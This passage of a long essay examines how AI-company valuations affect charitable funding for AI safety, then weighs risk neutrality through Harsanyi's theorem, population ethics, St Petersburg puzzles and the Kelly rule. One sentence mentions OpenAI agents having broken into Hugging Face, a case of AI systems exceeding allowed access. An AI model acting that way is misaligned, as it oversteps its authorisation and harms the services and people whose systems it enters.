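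The new money may make funding less concentrated but no more independent, because much of it depends on the value of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the value of that pledge has risen with the company's. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. At a valuation of $965 billion, the figures in Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* came to $86.8 billion. After the company listed at $1.5 trillion in November, Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, put it at $112 billion, 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. The pledge's value nearly tripled in nine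 months and could fall as quickly.

Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, but charities are already preparing for the donations. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment to supply many more recipients with mobile phones, and that Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion partly because it expects more money from others. If AI shares fell sharply before the donations arrived, organisations with different missions would be overextended at the same time.

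This dependence might have an advantage: if AI companies become more valuable because AI is advancing quickly, safety work may receive the most money when it is most urgent. Trammell thought it could go either way, since a boom might also mean that AI was well under control. The hedge fails if shares fall while the danger remains. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, sees a particular risk for independent scrutiny. Redwood Research, which examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and the next wave of such money depends on the value of Anthropic and OpenAI. An accident bad enough to make both companies' shares collapse would therefore reduce the money for investigating it.

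Stan's warning applies more to the next wave of money than to the money already available. Forbes India's *Change agents* valued the Anthropic stake of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donors, at about $500 million in mid-November 2025, compared with more than $20 billion in Moskovitz's fortune and the couple's foundation. The stake will have grown since then, but their giving could survive a collapse in AI shares alone. A general fall in technology shares, like the one in 2022, would hurt their giving much more.

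### Which bets are independent

There is less direct evidence that people in the field share assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive or which safety methods will work. The available evidence is mostly about personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from four rival laboratories combined. Spear's cites a Financial Times count of more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees who have pledged a tenth of their wealth to charity through Giving What We Can, an organisation close to effective altruism. People who read the same authors and attend the same conferences are more likely to make the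 same mistakes, but these ties do not show that they have done so.

For this purpose, two projects are independent if they would fail for different reasons. Two laboratories that use rival methods to study the inner workings of today's AI models would both lose most of their value if dangerous systems turned out to have a very different design, or if such systems arrived before either laboratory finished. A system for detecting new pathogens in sewage would still be useful in both cases, so it is a separate bet from either laboratory.

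A portfolio of otherwise independent projects may still depend on the same donors. Suppose twenty projects each have a 10 percent chance of success, and one funder supports them all but has a 20 percent chance of withdrawing before they finish. The chance of at least one success falls from 88 to 70 percent. If each project had its own, equally unreliable funder, the chance would be 81 percent. Having money from both Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation would reduce the risk from one company doing badly, but would do little about a fall in AI valuations across the industry.

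### When one failure harms everyone

In the cases so far, a failed project has achieved nothing. In *When the downside is limited and the upside is not*, the forum contributor simon argues that variety in outcomes is welcome when losses are limited, as with a health programme that might not work but is unlikely to hurt anyone. By contrast, AI safety research might help someone build more dangerous AI, and political lobbying might backfire on the organisations involved.

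Averaging over many independent projects doesn't protect against a disaster that wipes out everyone's gains, because each added project is another chance for one to happen. Suppose each of the twenty projects has a 10 percent chance of success and a 2 percent chance of causing such a disaster. The chance that at least one succeeds and none causes a disaster is 0.98²⁰ − 0.88²⁰, or 59 percent, compared with 88 percent when failures are harmless. With the disaster risk, the group's chance of success is highest with about 17 projects and falls to 44 percent with 40.

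Bankman-Fried's fraud was a limited disaster of this type. It cost effective altruists a large part of their expected funding and damaged the reputation of people who had never worked with him. Pollard reports that the movement's ideas are now recovering in technology circles, so the damage was not permanent. An engineered pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system might leave nobody to recover. Even a risk-neutral altruist would reject many such projects if she counted the harm to everyone, but she may count only her own stake, as the simple version of the portfolio argument encourages.

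### Advice for funders and for people choosing careers

Choosing the option with the highest expected value requires taking into account what everyone else is doing, because that affects how much a project adds. In the earlier example of twenty projects that rely on one premise, suppose that a single success is enough. A twenty-first person could join them with the same 10 percent chance of success, or take an unrelated project with only a 5 percent chance. Joining raises the chance that at least one project succeeds by about a tenth of a percentage point, while the unrelated project raises it by about 2.5 points. Relying on the shared premise is the better choice for the first five people, and the unrelated project is better from the sixth onwards. If the unrelated project were replaced by one that could work only when the shared premise is false, also with a 5 percent chance, it would add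 the full 5 points, because it would never succeed alongside the others.

These figures overstate the effect, because real premises are rarely all-or-nothing and people work better on what they are good at. They still suggest that someone choosing a career in a crowded field should ask what assumptions her colleagues share, and be willing to accept somewhat lower odds for work that would be useful if those assumptions were wrong. Where each success counts equally, as with the clinics, she should take the better odds.

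A funder can do the same with grants, and should also look at where its own money comes from. Transformer describes how Jeff Kaufman, who works on pathogen detection, reasoned that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities he supports, his own dollars are worth more now than later. That is right if the money arrives, but if it doesn't, a reserve will be worth more later. Multi-year grants backed by cash or short-term government debt partly achieve both giving now and holding a reserve, and they also suit recipients. *Maybe EA philanthropists should be invest more conservatively, actually* argues that steady funding helps nonprofits hire and keep skilled staff, and that a larger but more volatile stream may achieve less.

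Employees of AI companies have the most concentrated position. An Anthropic employee's salary, savings and planned donations may all depend on the company, and so does its match for donated equity, which Pollard says it pays in its own shares. Selling some shares as soon as the rules allow would lower her expected return if she is optimistic about AI, but it would leave her with something to give when other donors in her field have least. Charities can also reduce this risk. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he expects midsize donors to play an outsize role.

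Projects that could harm everyone need a different rule, because neither the people running them nor their funders would bear most of the loss. Those who would bear it, or their representatives, should be able to veto such a project, and a funder can make that a condition of the grant.

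## Harsanyi's theorem and whether impartial concern for everyone requires risk neutrality

A veto protects people from gambles that are bad for them, but a cautious planner may also turn down gambles that are good for everyone who bears the risk. The best-known argument that impartial altruists should be risk-neutral starts from such cases. Unlike the smallness argument, it does not depend on the size of the stake.

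Suppose two people each have 1 unit of welfare and care only about their own expected welfare. They are offered a fair coin toss that would take both of them to 2.2 on heads and to 0 on tails. Each expects 1.1 with the toss and 1 without it, so both want it. A planner who maximizes the expected square root of total welfare values the status quo at √2, about 1.41, and the toss at ½√4.4, about 1.05, so she refuses it. Her refusal violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that if a prospect is better for every person, it is better overall.

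If each person had a separate coin, she would still refuse for two people but accept for five, because some people's wins would offset other people's losses. If everyone shared one coin, as in Cowen's game, she would refuse however many people there were.

### What Harsanyi proved

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, showed that this conflict is quite general. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives a precise version. Take a fixed, finite set of people and a finite set of outcomes, and let a lottery be any assignment of probabilities to the outcomes. The theorem has three premises:

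- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse, satisfies the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The axioms require a ranking to compare every pair of lotteries, to be transitive, to treat no outcome as infinitely better than another, and to satisfy independence. Independence means that if A is better than B, then a 30 percent chance of A is better than a 30 percent chance of B when the other 70 percent is the same in both cases. If a ranking satisfies the axioms, there is a utility function such that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

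Let uᵢ be person i's utility function and U the social one. The theorem states that

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where every weight aᵢ is positive and b is a constant. The planner must maximize the expected value of a weighted sum.

The proof is short if every combination of individual utilities occurs in some outcome, a simplifying assumption that *Measure of Morality* (2025) also makes. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, Pareto makes them equally good overall. The social score is therefore a function F of the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries with lists x and y, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities in the two lotteries. The social score is also the average of the two lotteries' scores, because the planner maximizes expected utility as well. Hence F(½x + ½y) = ½F(x) + ½F(y),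 and the same holds for a coin with any bias, with the weights adjusted to match. A function that satisfies this for every such mixture must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Mongin (1994) notes that this result requires only that the planner be indifferent whenever everyone else is. The weights are positive because Pareto also says that a lottery is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for no one.

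The proof also shows where the cautious planner goes wrong. The coin gives each person an expected 1.1, so both people are indifferent between it and a sure 1.1 each. But she scores the coin at 1.05 and the sure 1.1 each at √2.2, or about 1.48, so she prefers the sure 1.1.

According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a planner who violates the Pareto principle only slightly must still use something close to a weighted sum of people's utilities.

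### Neutral about utility or about welfare?

The numbers in the theorem represent how lotteries rank for a person, and the premises don't make them a measure of how well that person's life goes. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this the "standard objection". The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark pressed it hardest. If a function u orders a person's outcomes correctly, so does its square root or its cube. Expected utility theory uses u because its average predicts the ranking of lotteries, but one of the other functions might be the one that measures welfare.

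If we change the example so that each person's utility is the square root of their own welfare, the shared coin gives each of them an expected utility of ½√2.2, or 0.74, compared with 1 for keeping what they have. Both refuse it, and so does a planner who adds up their utilities. She is risk-neutral about total utility, as the theorem requires, but risk-averse about total welfare.

This doesn't help the planner who takes the square root of the total. Suppose these same cautious people face a choice between 1.1 units each and a coin toss that gives one person 4 units and the other none. Each person values the toss at 1 and the equal shares at 1.05, so both prefer equal shares. The planner values the toss at 2 and the equal shares at 1.48, so she chooses the toss. As long as each person's utility depends only on their own welfare, no choice of individual utilities can make her choices satisfy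 Pareto, because the square root of a sum cannot be written as a sum of separate terms for each person.

The theorem therefore rules out caution about total welfare but permits caution that people ought to have on their own behalf, which can be just as strong. If winning a bet doubles everyone's welfare and losing reduces it to zero, a planner who adds the square roots of people's welfare needs a 71 percent chance of winning to accept, as does the planner who takes the square root of the total.

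### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Broome defends Harsanyi by treating the two scales as the same, a claim he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli. Under this hypothesis, one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives her at least as great an expected amount of good. If that is true, nobody's good can be concave in her welfare, and the sum in Harsanyi's theorem is total welfare. His reason, in a passage that Greaves quotes, is that he doubts we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another, and he thinks we get one by weighing goods against each other under risk.

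Broome treats comparisons between people in much the same way. Nebel explains that, for Broome, judging whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another is judging which benefit is larger. The weights in the theorem then become part of the scales on which benefits are measured. They make no difference to the shared coin, because both people want it.

Sen thought that he did have an independent idea of welfare, which he found by introspection. Harsanyi replied that refusing the name "welfare" to the numbers the planner adds up was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Whether the identification is a discovery or just a choice of words depends on whether anything other than risk can fix the scale. Greaves finds three candidates:

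- If welfare is happiness and happiness comes in discrete steps, one could count the steps between two states.
- Neuroscience might find that happiness depends on some physical quantity, such as a rate of neural firing, that has its own natural units.
- If a good life were made up of separate components such as health and education, and the value of each did not depend on the others, one could add up the components.

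Each of these alternatives has serious problems. Nobody knows whether happiness comes in steps, or what its physical basis is, and the value of education depends on health. Even if we could count steps of happiness, the count might be a poor guide to what matters, because there could be many tiny steps between two states that everyone regards as nearly equally good. The scale based on lotteries at least tracks how much a change matters to the person.

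Greaves concludes that "well-being" had no settled scale before decision theory. She likens this to asking whether one cubic package is twice as big as another, which has no answer until someone chooses between side length, face area and volume. In her view, Harsanyi chose a reasonable scale and then proved something about it. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds their proposal normatively inadequate. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism differently. Greaves describes their approach as adding a separate measure of welfare and then axioms that tie it to choices under risk, and she objects that this measure means nothing until something fixes what it measures.

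Greaves is probably right that no independent scale of welfare is well enough established to refute Harsanyi, but her defence makes his conclusion much less useful for justifying a double-or-nothing bet. If a 51 percent chance of a life twice as long and a 49 percent chance of immediate death is a bad bet for an ordinary person, then on Broome's scale the longer life must be less than 1.96 times (1/0.51) as good as the life she would otherwise have. Risk neutrality about welfare is then guaranteed, but only because we decided which risks were worth taking before we measured welfare, so it can't be used to persuade someone who would refuse the bet for herself.

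### Objections to the premises

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and the outcome is equally good whichever of them gets it. Independence implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than giving the kidney to the first patient. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both a fair chance. A common reply is that a patient denied a fair chance suffers an additional wrong, so losing the toss is a different outcome from never having had one. The coin toss can then be better without violating independence, but the planner has to include more than people's welfare when describing outcomes.

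Even if Diamond is right, his objection is not a reason to avoid spread in the total. Exactly one patient gets a kidney in every case, so the total does not vary. Cowen's coin also gives everyone on Earth the same chance of survival, so it is fair in Diamond's sense.

Ex post egalitarians, who care about how equal the final outcome is, reject ex ante Pareto. Suppose two people can either have 1 each or toss a coin that gives one of them 2.2 and the other 0. Each expects to gain from the toss, but an egalitarian may refuse it because it is certain to end in inequality. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend this sort of refusal in "Decide As You Would With Full Information!" The egalitarian would prefer 1 each whichever way the coin lands, so she can refuse the toss without knowing the result.

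That argument fails when a single coin toss decides the outcome for both people. A fully informed planner would toss the coin if it were going to land heads, but not if it were going to land tails. There is also no inequality to avoid, since the two people end up equal either way.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, and some of them refuse the shared coin. An ex post prioritarian might maximize the expected sum of the square roots of people's welfare. In the original example, where both people want the toss, she scores it at 1.48 and the status quo at 2. But she would also refuse the gamble on behalf of one person living alone, even though it is better for him and there is nobody else who could have priority. An ex ante prioritarian takes the square root of each person's expected welfare instead. She accepts the coin, since √1.1 is more than 1,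 but violates independence for the same reason as Diamond's view does.

Another objection is that unanimity may rest on factual mistakes. According to Greaves, Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue that people's tastes deserve deference but their empirical beliefs do not. Two people may both want a bet only because each is sure that the other will lose. This objection matters whenever people disagree about the odds, as they do in most real gambles with the world, but it doesn't apply to Cowen's bet because he stipulated the odds.

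Finally, one can deny that expected utility theory is right for individuals. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem that doesn't assume it is. With a fixed population, the planner averages everyone's prospects into one, as if she had an equal chance of being each person, and ranks the averaged prospects by whatever standard is right for a single person.

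In one of their examples, that standard squares the probabilities of doing at least as well as each level, as the cautious beachgoer did, which turns caution about risk into concern about inequality. Four people with 1 unit each are collectively better off than four with 5, 0, 1 and 1, by a score of 1 to 0.81. But a group with 5, 0, 0 and 0 beats a group with 1, 1, 0 and 0, by 0.31 to 0.25. The ranking reverses even though, in both comparisons, the first two people face the same change and the last two are unaffected.

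A planner like this can refuse the shared coin without violating Pareto, because each person would refuse it too: squaring the one-half chance of 2.2 gives it a weight of only a quarter. But she violates Pareto in other cases. Suppose one person has 10 units for certain, and the other can have either 1 for certain or a fair coin flip between 0 and 3.8. The second person values the coin at 0.95, so he prefers the sure thing, and the first person is unaffected. But the planner's averaged prospect scores 3.25 without the coin and 3.69 with it, so she makes the second person take a gamble that is worse for him. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, given their axioms, a suitably strong Pareto principle holds only if the individual ranking satisfies a version of independence. Lara Buchak defends a theory of this family, and a later section discusses whether it is right for bets with humanity's survival.

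Dropping the other axioms weakens the result much less. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), by the same three authors, keeps independence and still derives expected total utility for a finite population, even if some lives are infinitely better than others or impossible to compare.

### When the gamble changes who exists

Harsanyi's theorem applies to lotteries in which the same people exist whatever happens, but in Cowen's game, winning creates billions of people and losing prevents all future generations from existing. Playing is worse for everyone now alive, because each of them faces a 49 percent chance of death and gains nothing from a second Earth in a universe they can never visit. Ex ante Pareto, applied only to them, therefore rules out playing.

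The popular version of the argument omits this. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, presents the theorem as a compelling argument for total utilitarianism. But the Harsanyi passage it quotes describes social welfare as the arithmetical mean of everyone's utilities. The mean and the sum rank outcomes the same way when the population is fixed, but adding a second, equally happy Earth doubles the sum and leaves the mean unchanged.

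McCarthy and colleagues extend their theorem by treating non-existence as one more state that a possible person can be in. They need four assumptions:

- Two lotteries are equally good if they give every possible person the same prospect.
- If the members of a group are certain to share one fate, the group's prospects rank in the same order as they would for one member alone.
- Swapping people's identities within one branch of a lottery makes no difference.
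- Adding the same chance of non-existence to two prospects does not change which is better.

The first of these already implies that a 1 percent chance that everybody dies is as bad as the certain death of a randomly chosen 1 percent, if nobody's birth depends on the result, because both give each living person the same prospect. So, contrary to a common thought, extinction can be worse only because of the people it prevents from existing.

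Given the four assumptions, the planner again averages everyone's prospects, now including those of people who may never exist. Suppose both Earths in Cowen's game hold the same number of people with equally good lives, ignoring the years present people have already lived. If the planner declines, only half of the possible people exist, so the averaged prospect is a 50 percent chance of a good life. If she plays, each possible person has a 51 percent chance. She should play if a higher chance of a good life is better than a lower one.

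This argument barely depends on attitudes to risk. A planner who squares probabilities compares 0.26 with 0.25 and plays. A planner for whom utility is the square root of a person's welfare also plays, because both options offer the same good life and differ only in how likely it is. The Sen–Weymark objection doesn't affect this argument. Both planners needed a 71 percent chance of winning when winning would double each person's welfare, but any chance above one half is enough when it would double the number of people. On this account, whether to play Cowen's game depends on how we value creating people.

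The four assumptions leave that question open. The table shows what several of the views that McCarthy and colleagues discuss imply for the game.

| View of non-existence | Verdict on a 51 percent chance of two Earths |
|---|---|
| It counts as zero, and good lives count as more | Play |
| It equals a critical level of utility, and these lives are above it | Play |
| It is not comparable with lives between −10 and 10, and these lives are at 100 | Play |
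| The same, but these lives are at 1 | Neither option is better |
| It is not comparable with any life | Neither option is better |
| Prospects matter only on condition that the person exists | The two options are equally good |

The last row is a form of average utilitarianism that divides expected total utility by expected population size. McCarthy and colleagues note that Harsanyi seems to have endorsed the idea behind it in correspondence. A more familiar form maximizes expected average utility. If an empty world scores zero, this form favors declining the game, because playing has an expected average of 0.51 and declining has an average of 1. However, it violates the first of the four assumptions.

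Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023), derive a total view without comparing any life with non-existence. Their main axiom covers only people who are certain to exist. Their example has two states, which we can take to be equally likely. Ann exists only in the first, with a welfare of 1, whatever anyone chooses. Bob exists in both. Under one option he gets 1 in the first state and 7 in the second, and under the other he gets 9 and 1. The second option is better for Bob by stochastic dominance, and Ann's prospects are the same under both, so the axiom ranks the second option higher. Expected average utilitarianism ranks the first option higher, by 4 to 3. So does a planner who maximizes the expected logarithm of total welfare, because the totals are 2 and 7 under the first option and 10 and 1 under the second.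 Both favour the option that is worse for Bob only because Ann exists in the first state, even though the choice does not affect her.

Spears and Zuber arrive at a similar family of views from the principle that, if some possible people are more likely to exist than others, it is better to give the higher welfare to those more likely to exist. The family includes prioritarian views, which add up a concave function of each person's welfare. Even these are linear in the number of people at any given level of welfare, so a prioritarian of this kind who thinks the new lives are above the critical level will play.

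There are reasonable objections to the extension. Many people think that existence cannot be better for someone than non-existence, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody to be worse off. McCarthy and colleagues take no position on this. They need only the weaker claim that a world containing one person with a terrible life is worse than an empty world, and that good lives might be treated the same way. Others reject the total view because it leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. A critical level set above lives barely worth living avoids this conclusion, as does a wide enough neutral range, but neither rules out taking the coin flip if the lives on the second Earth are good.

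A more direct objection is that the planner treats a person alive today and a person who might never exist as interchangeable. Someone who gives priority to people who will exist anyway rejects the third assumption, and can refuse Cowen's game on their behalf at any odds. She then has to say whether future generations on the first Earth count, since their existence also depends on the coin. If she ignores them, her view implies that extinction is no worse than the deaths of the people now alive. If she counts them, she needs a reason to exclude the people of the second Earth, whose lives would be just as good.

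## Repeated bets, ruin and the Kelly rule

A planner who gives full weight to the people on the second Earth will accept Cowen's flip, and if she wins, she will have the same reason to accept another. The table shows the results if she decides in advance how many rounds to play, with today's Earth given a value of 1.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
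|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | about 1 million | 1.49 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.24 |

Playing ten rounds gives a 99.88 percent chance of ending with nothing. A planner who is risk-neutral about total welfare still prefers ten rounds to none, and eleven to ten, because each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02. No number of rounds is best, since one more would always be better. But if she never stops, she is certain to lose everything eventually (on average, around the second flip), so that policy has an expected value of zero. If Cowen allowed at most ten rounds, her best choice would be to play all ten.

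A concave utility function doesn't prevent this. The agent with square-root utility refuses a 51 percent chance of doubling total welfare, but if each win quadrupled welfare, her expected utility would grow by 2 percent a round and she would have no best stopping point either. At fixed odds, only a utility function with an upper limit rules out the problem for every possible prize. The next section considers whether value has such a limit.

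### St Petersburg and Satan's apple

Nicolaus Bernoulli described the St Petersburg game in 1713. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the payout is $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the expected payout, so the total is infinite. Yet Peters (2011) reports in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that people rarely offer more than $10 to play. Gabriel Cramer pointed out that nobody could pay out the largest amounts. Capping the payouts at about $1 billion reduces the expected payout to about $15. Daniel Bernoulli assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, which makes the game worth $2 to someone with no other money. Cramer used the square root instead, which makes it worth about $2.90. As Constantin notes, faster-growing payouts make the game's value infinite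 again even with logarithmic utility.

Cowen's player can turn his game into a St Petersburg game by choosing the number of rounds at random. If the chance of playing n rounds is proportional to 1/n², her expected number of Earths is infinite, because 1.02ⁿ eventually outgrows n². Her chance of survival is 36 percent. If she adds ten compulsory rounds to whatever number she draws, her chance of survival falls to about 0.04 percent, but her expected number of Earths is still infinite, so expected value alone gives her no reason to prefer the safer version.

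Similar puzzles arise even without chance. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any finite number of them, but if she takes infinitely many she is expelled from the Garden, which she wants to avoid above all. Satan tells her to consider the pieces one at a time. If she takes finitely many of the others, she can add the first piece without being expelled. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway and might as well have the first piece too. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

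The same argument works for the coin, if Cowen keeps offering flips whether or not the player accepts. Flipping in a given round raises her expected value by 2 percent if she flips in only finitely many other rounds, and makes her no worse off if she flips in infinitely many, since she will lose everything anyway. So flipping is never the worse choice in any one round, but flipping in every round guarantees extinction. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern as a series of choices whose value rises towards a limit, while the choice at the limit is worth much less.

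Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that when there are infinitely many pieces, the best choice about each piece need not be part of the best overall plan. If Eve can bind herself to a plan, she should take some large finite number, though no number is best. If she can't, and is sure that taking one piece will not influence her later choices, they accept that she is rationally required to take every piece. They attribute her misfortune to her inability to bind herself, not to irrationality. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that we should reject this defence. It is especially hard to accept when the result is certain extinction, because a planner who knows that her decision rule will destroy the world unless someone binds her has a strong reason to doubt the rule.

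The usual remedy is to require bounded utility. Arntzenius and colleagues prefer not to require this, because some apparently coherent people have unbounded utility. Their example is a Methuselah who would prefer any chance of a longer life, however small, to a sure dollar if the extra life were long enough.

### The Kelly rule

Ruin is a loss that ends all further play, such as bankruptcy or extinction. Money can be divided, so a gambler can avoid ruin by never staking all of it. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake when the same bet can be repeated indefinitely. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* explains that he began by observing that a gambler who maximizes expected wealth bets everything each time and loses everything the first time a bet fails.

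Suppose a gambler stakes a fraction f of her wealth on an even-money bet that she wins with probability p. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. After n rounds with k wins, her starting wealth W₀ has become

W₀(1 + f)ᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The logarithm of her wealth has grown on average by (k/n) ln(1 + f) + (1 − k/n) ln(1 − f) per round. Over a long run, the share of wins k/n settles near p, so this growth rate settles near

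g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is also the expected change in log wealth from a single round. Its slope, p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), is zero when f = 2p − 1. With a 51 percent chance of winning, the gambler's wealth therefore typically grows fastest when she stakes 2 percent of it each round. It then grows by about 0.02 percent a round, which doubles her money in about 3,500 rounds. She breaks even at a stake of about 4 percent, and above that her fortune tends to shrink even though every bet is in her favour. The 2 and 4 percent shares are the same as for the donor with logarithmic returns.

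The derivation shows that someone who stakes the Kelly fraction is almost certain, after enough rounds, to be richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, quotes the economist Harry Markowitz's stronger claim that, with probability one, the Kelly bettor eventually gets ahead and stays ahead forever.

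*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the long run "can be quite long" for risky investments. In the 51 percent game, a Kelly bettor still has about a 16 percent chance of having less than she started with after 10,000 rounds. Ziemba reports a simulation of 1,000 gamblers who each began with $1,000 and made 700 bets with a 14 percent advantage. The median Kelly bettor finished with $17,269 and the unluckiest with $18. When gamblers staked half as much, the median was $8,043 and the minimum $145.

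### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that a Kelly bettor is almost certain to end up richer. But as he argued in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), it doesn't follow that her strategy has the highest expected utility, even approximately, no matter how many rounds there are.

Suppose a gambler's utility is the square root of her wealth. In the 51 percent game, she maximizes her expected utility by staking about 4 percent of her wealth each round. Her typical fortune then hardly grows, and a Kelly bettor will almost certainly overtake her. But after 10,000 rounds her expected utility is about 65 percent higher than if she had followed Kelly, because of the rare runs in which she becomes extremely rich. Someone whose utility is −1 divided by wealth should stake about 1 percent, and someone who is risk-neutral about money should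 stake everything.

Ziemba recommends Kelly betting and thinks it valuable in practice, but he concedes that Samuelson's objections to it are theoretically correct. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) likewise describes the criticism as aimed less at the consistency of Kelly's result than at the claim that all investors should follow it.

Bankman-Fried wrote that if he had $100,000 and a one-off 10 percent chance of winning 10,000 times his stake, the Kelly bet would be $10,000, but he would bet about $50,000 because his utility was closer to linear. Constantin replied that he had misunderstood the rule, which does not assume logarithmic utility and suits anyone who wants the most money in the long run. She argued that betting more than the Kelly amount makes sense only for someone who cares about scenarios with a probability of zero.

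One of her readers pointed out the mistake. Scenarios with a combined probability of zero add nothing to an expected value. After any finite number of all-in bets, the gambler has a tiny but positive chance of having won them all, and the high expected value comes from that outcome. Constantin is right that the Kelly rule can be derived without assuming logarithmic utility, but a gambler with linear utility makes no mathematical error by betting more than the rule recommends. She has a stronger point when she asks whether anyone should let such unlikely outcomes determine their choices, though the Kelly rule doesn't settle that.

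### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters doubts that expected values are the right place to start. He and his colleagues call their approach ergodicity economics. A common example in this literature is a fair coin that raises a gambler's wealth by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails. Her expected wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But one head and one tail multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so if she keeps playing she typically loses about 5 percent a round. The average across many gamblers rises only because a few become very rich.

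A quantity is ergodic if its average across many parallel copies of a process equals its average over time in one copy. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic. Peters argues that the average across copies matters only if it matches what one gambler experiences over time, or if the gamblers can share their winnings. Otherwise, he argues, a gambler should look at how her own wealth grows over time. For the St Petersburg game, this approach gives the same formula as Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility without assuming anything about utility. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) puts the burden of proof on anyone who uses expected values, and *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) proposes modelling people as optimizing what happens to their wealth over time.

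There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* describes an experiment in which participants chose as if they had roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth, and roughly linear utility when gambles added or subtracted fixed amounts. Toda (2023) complains in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* that the approach has produced few testable implications. This experiment tested one, so "pseudoscience" seems too harsh.

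The more serious difficulty is that describing behaviour successfully does not show that expected utility is a mistake. The axioms behind expected utility, set out in the previous section, concern preferences between single lotteries. They don't assume that a gamble will be repeated, or that the gambler will ever experience the average. The square-root gambler who stakes 4 percent may know that her typical fortune will barely grow, and still prefer the small chance of great wealth. Peters can tell her how to make her wealth grow reliably, but he needs a further argument that she ought to want this.

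Peters makes an exception for small donors to a common cause, because they in effect share their winnings. For these donors, his view leads to the portfolio argument and has the same weakness when their bets fail together.

### Why Kelly does not settle the planet bet

Cowen's player must stake the whole Earth or nothing, so she can't choose the size of her bet as Kelly's gambler does. Ziemba notes that when money comes in indivisible units, a Kelly bettor rounds her stakes down and never bets her last unit. Humanity has only one Earth, so under this rule it would never play. Refusing is appealing when the chance of winning is 51 percent, but the rule also forbids playing at 99.9999 percent. Similarly, the donor with logarithmic returns would stake a cause's whole funding only on a certainty.

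The long-run argument cannot justify so strict a rule. There is no long run if humanity faces the flip only once. With repeated flips, a Kelly bettor who always refuses is almost certain to end up better off than someone who always plays, but Samuelson said this kind of superiority was not enough. Making the stake divisible wouldn't help. Suppose humanity had a hundred Earths and could stake any number of them on each 51 percent flip. A planner with logarithmic utility would stake two, a square-root planner four, and a planner who was risk-neutral about total welfare all hundred. They disagree about how much additional worlds are worth, and Kelly's derivation provides no basis for deciding who is right.

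### Ruin avoidance as a principle

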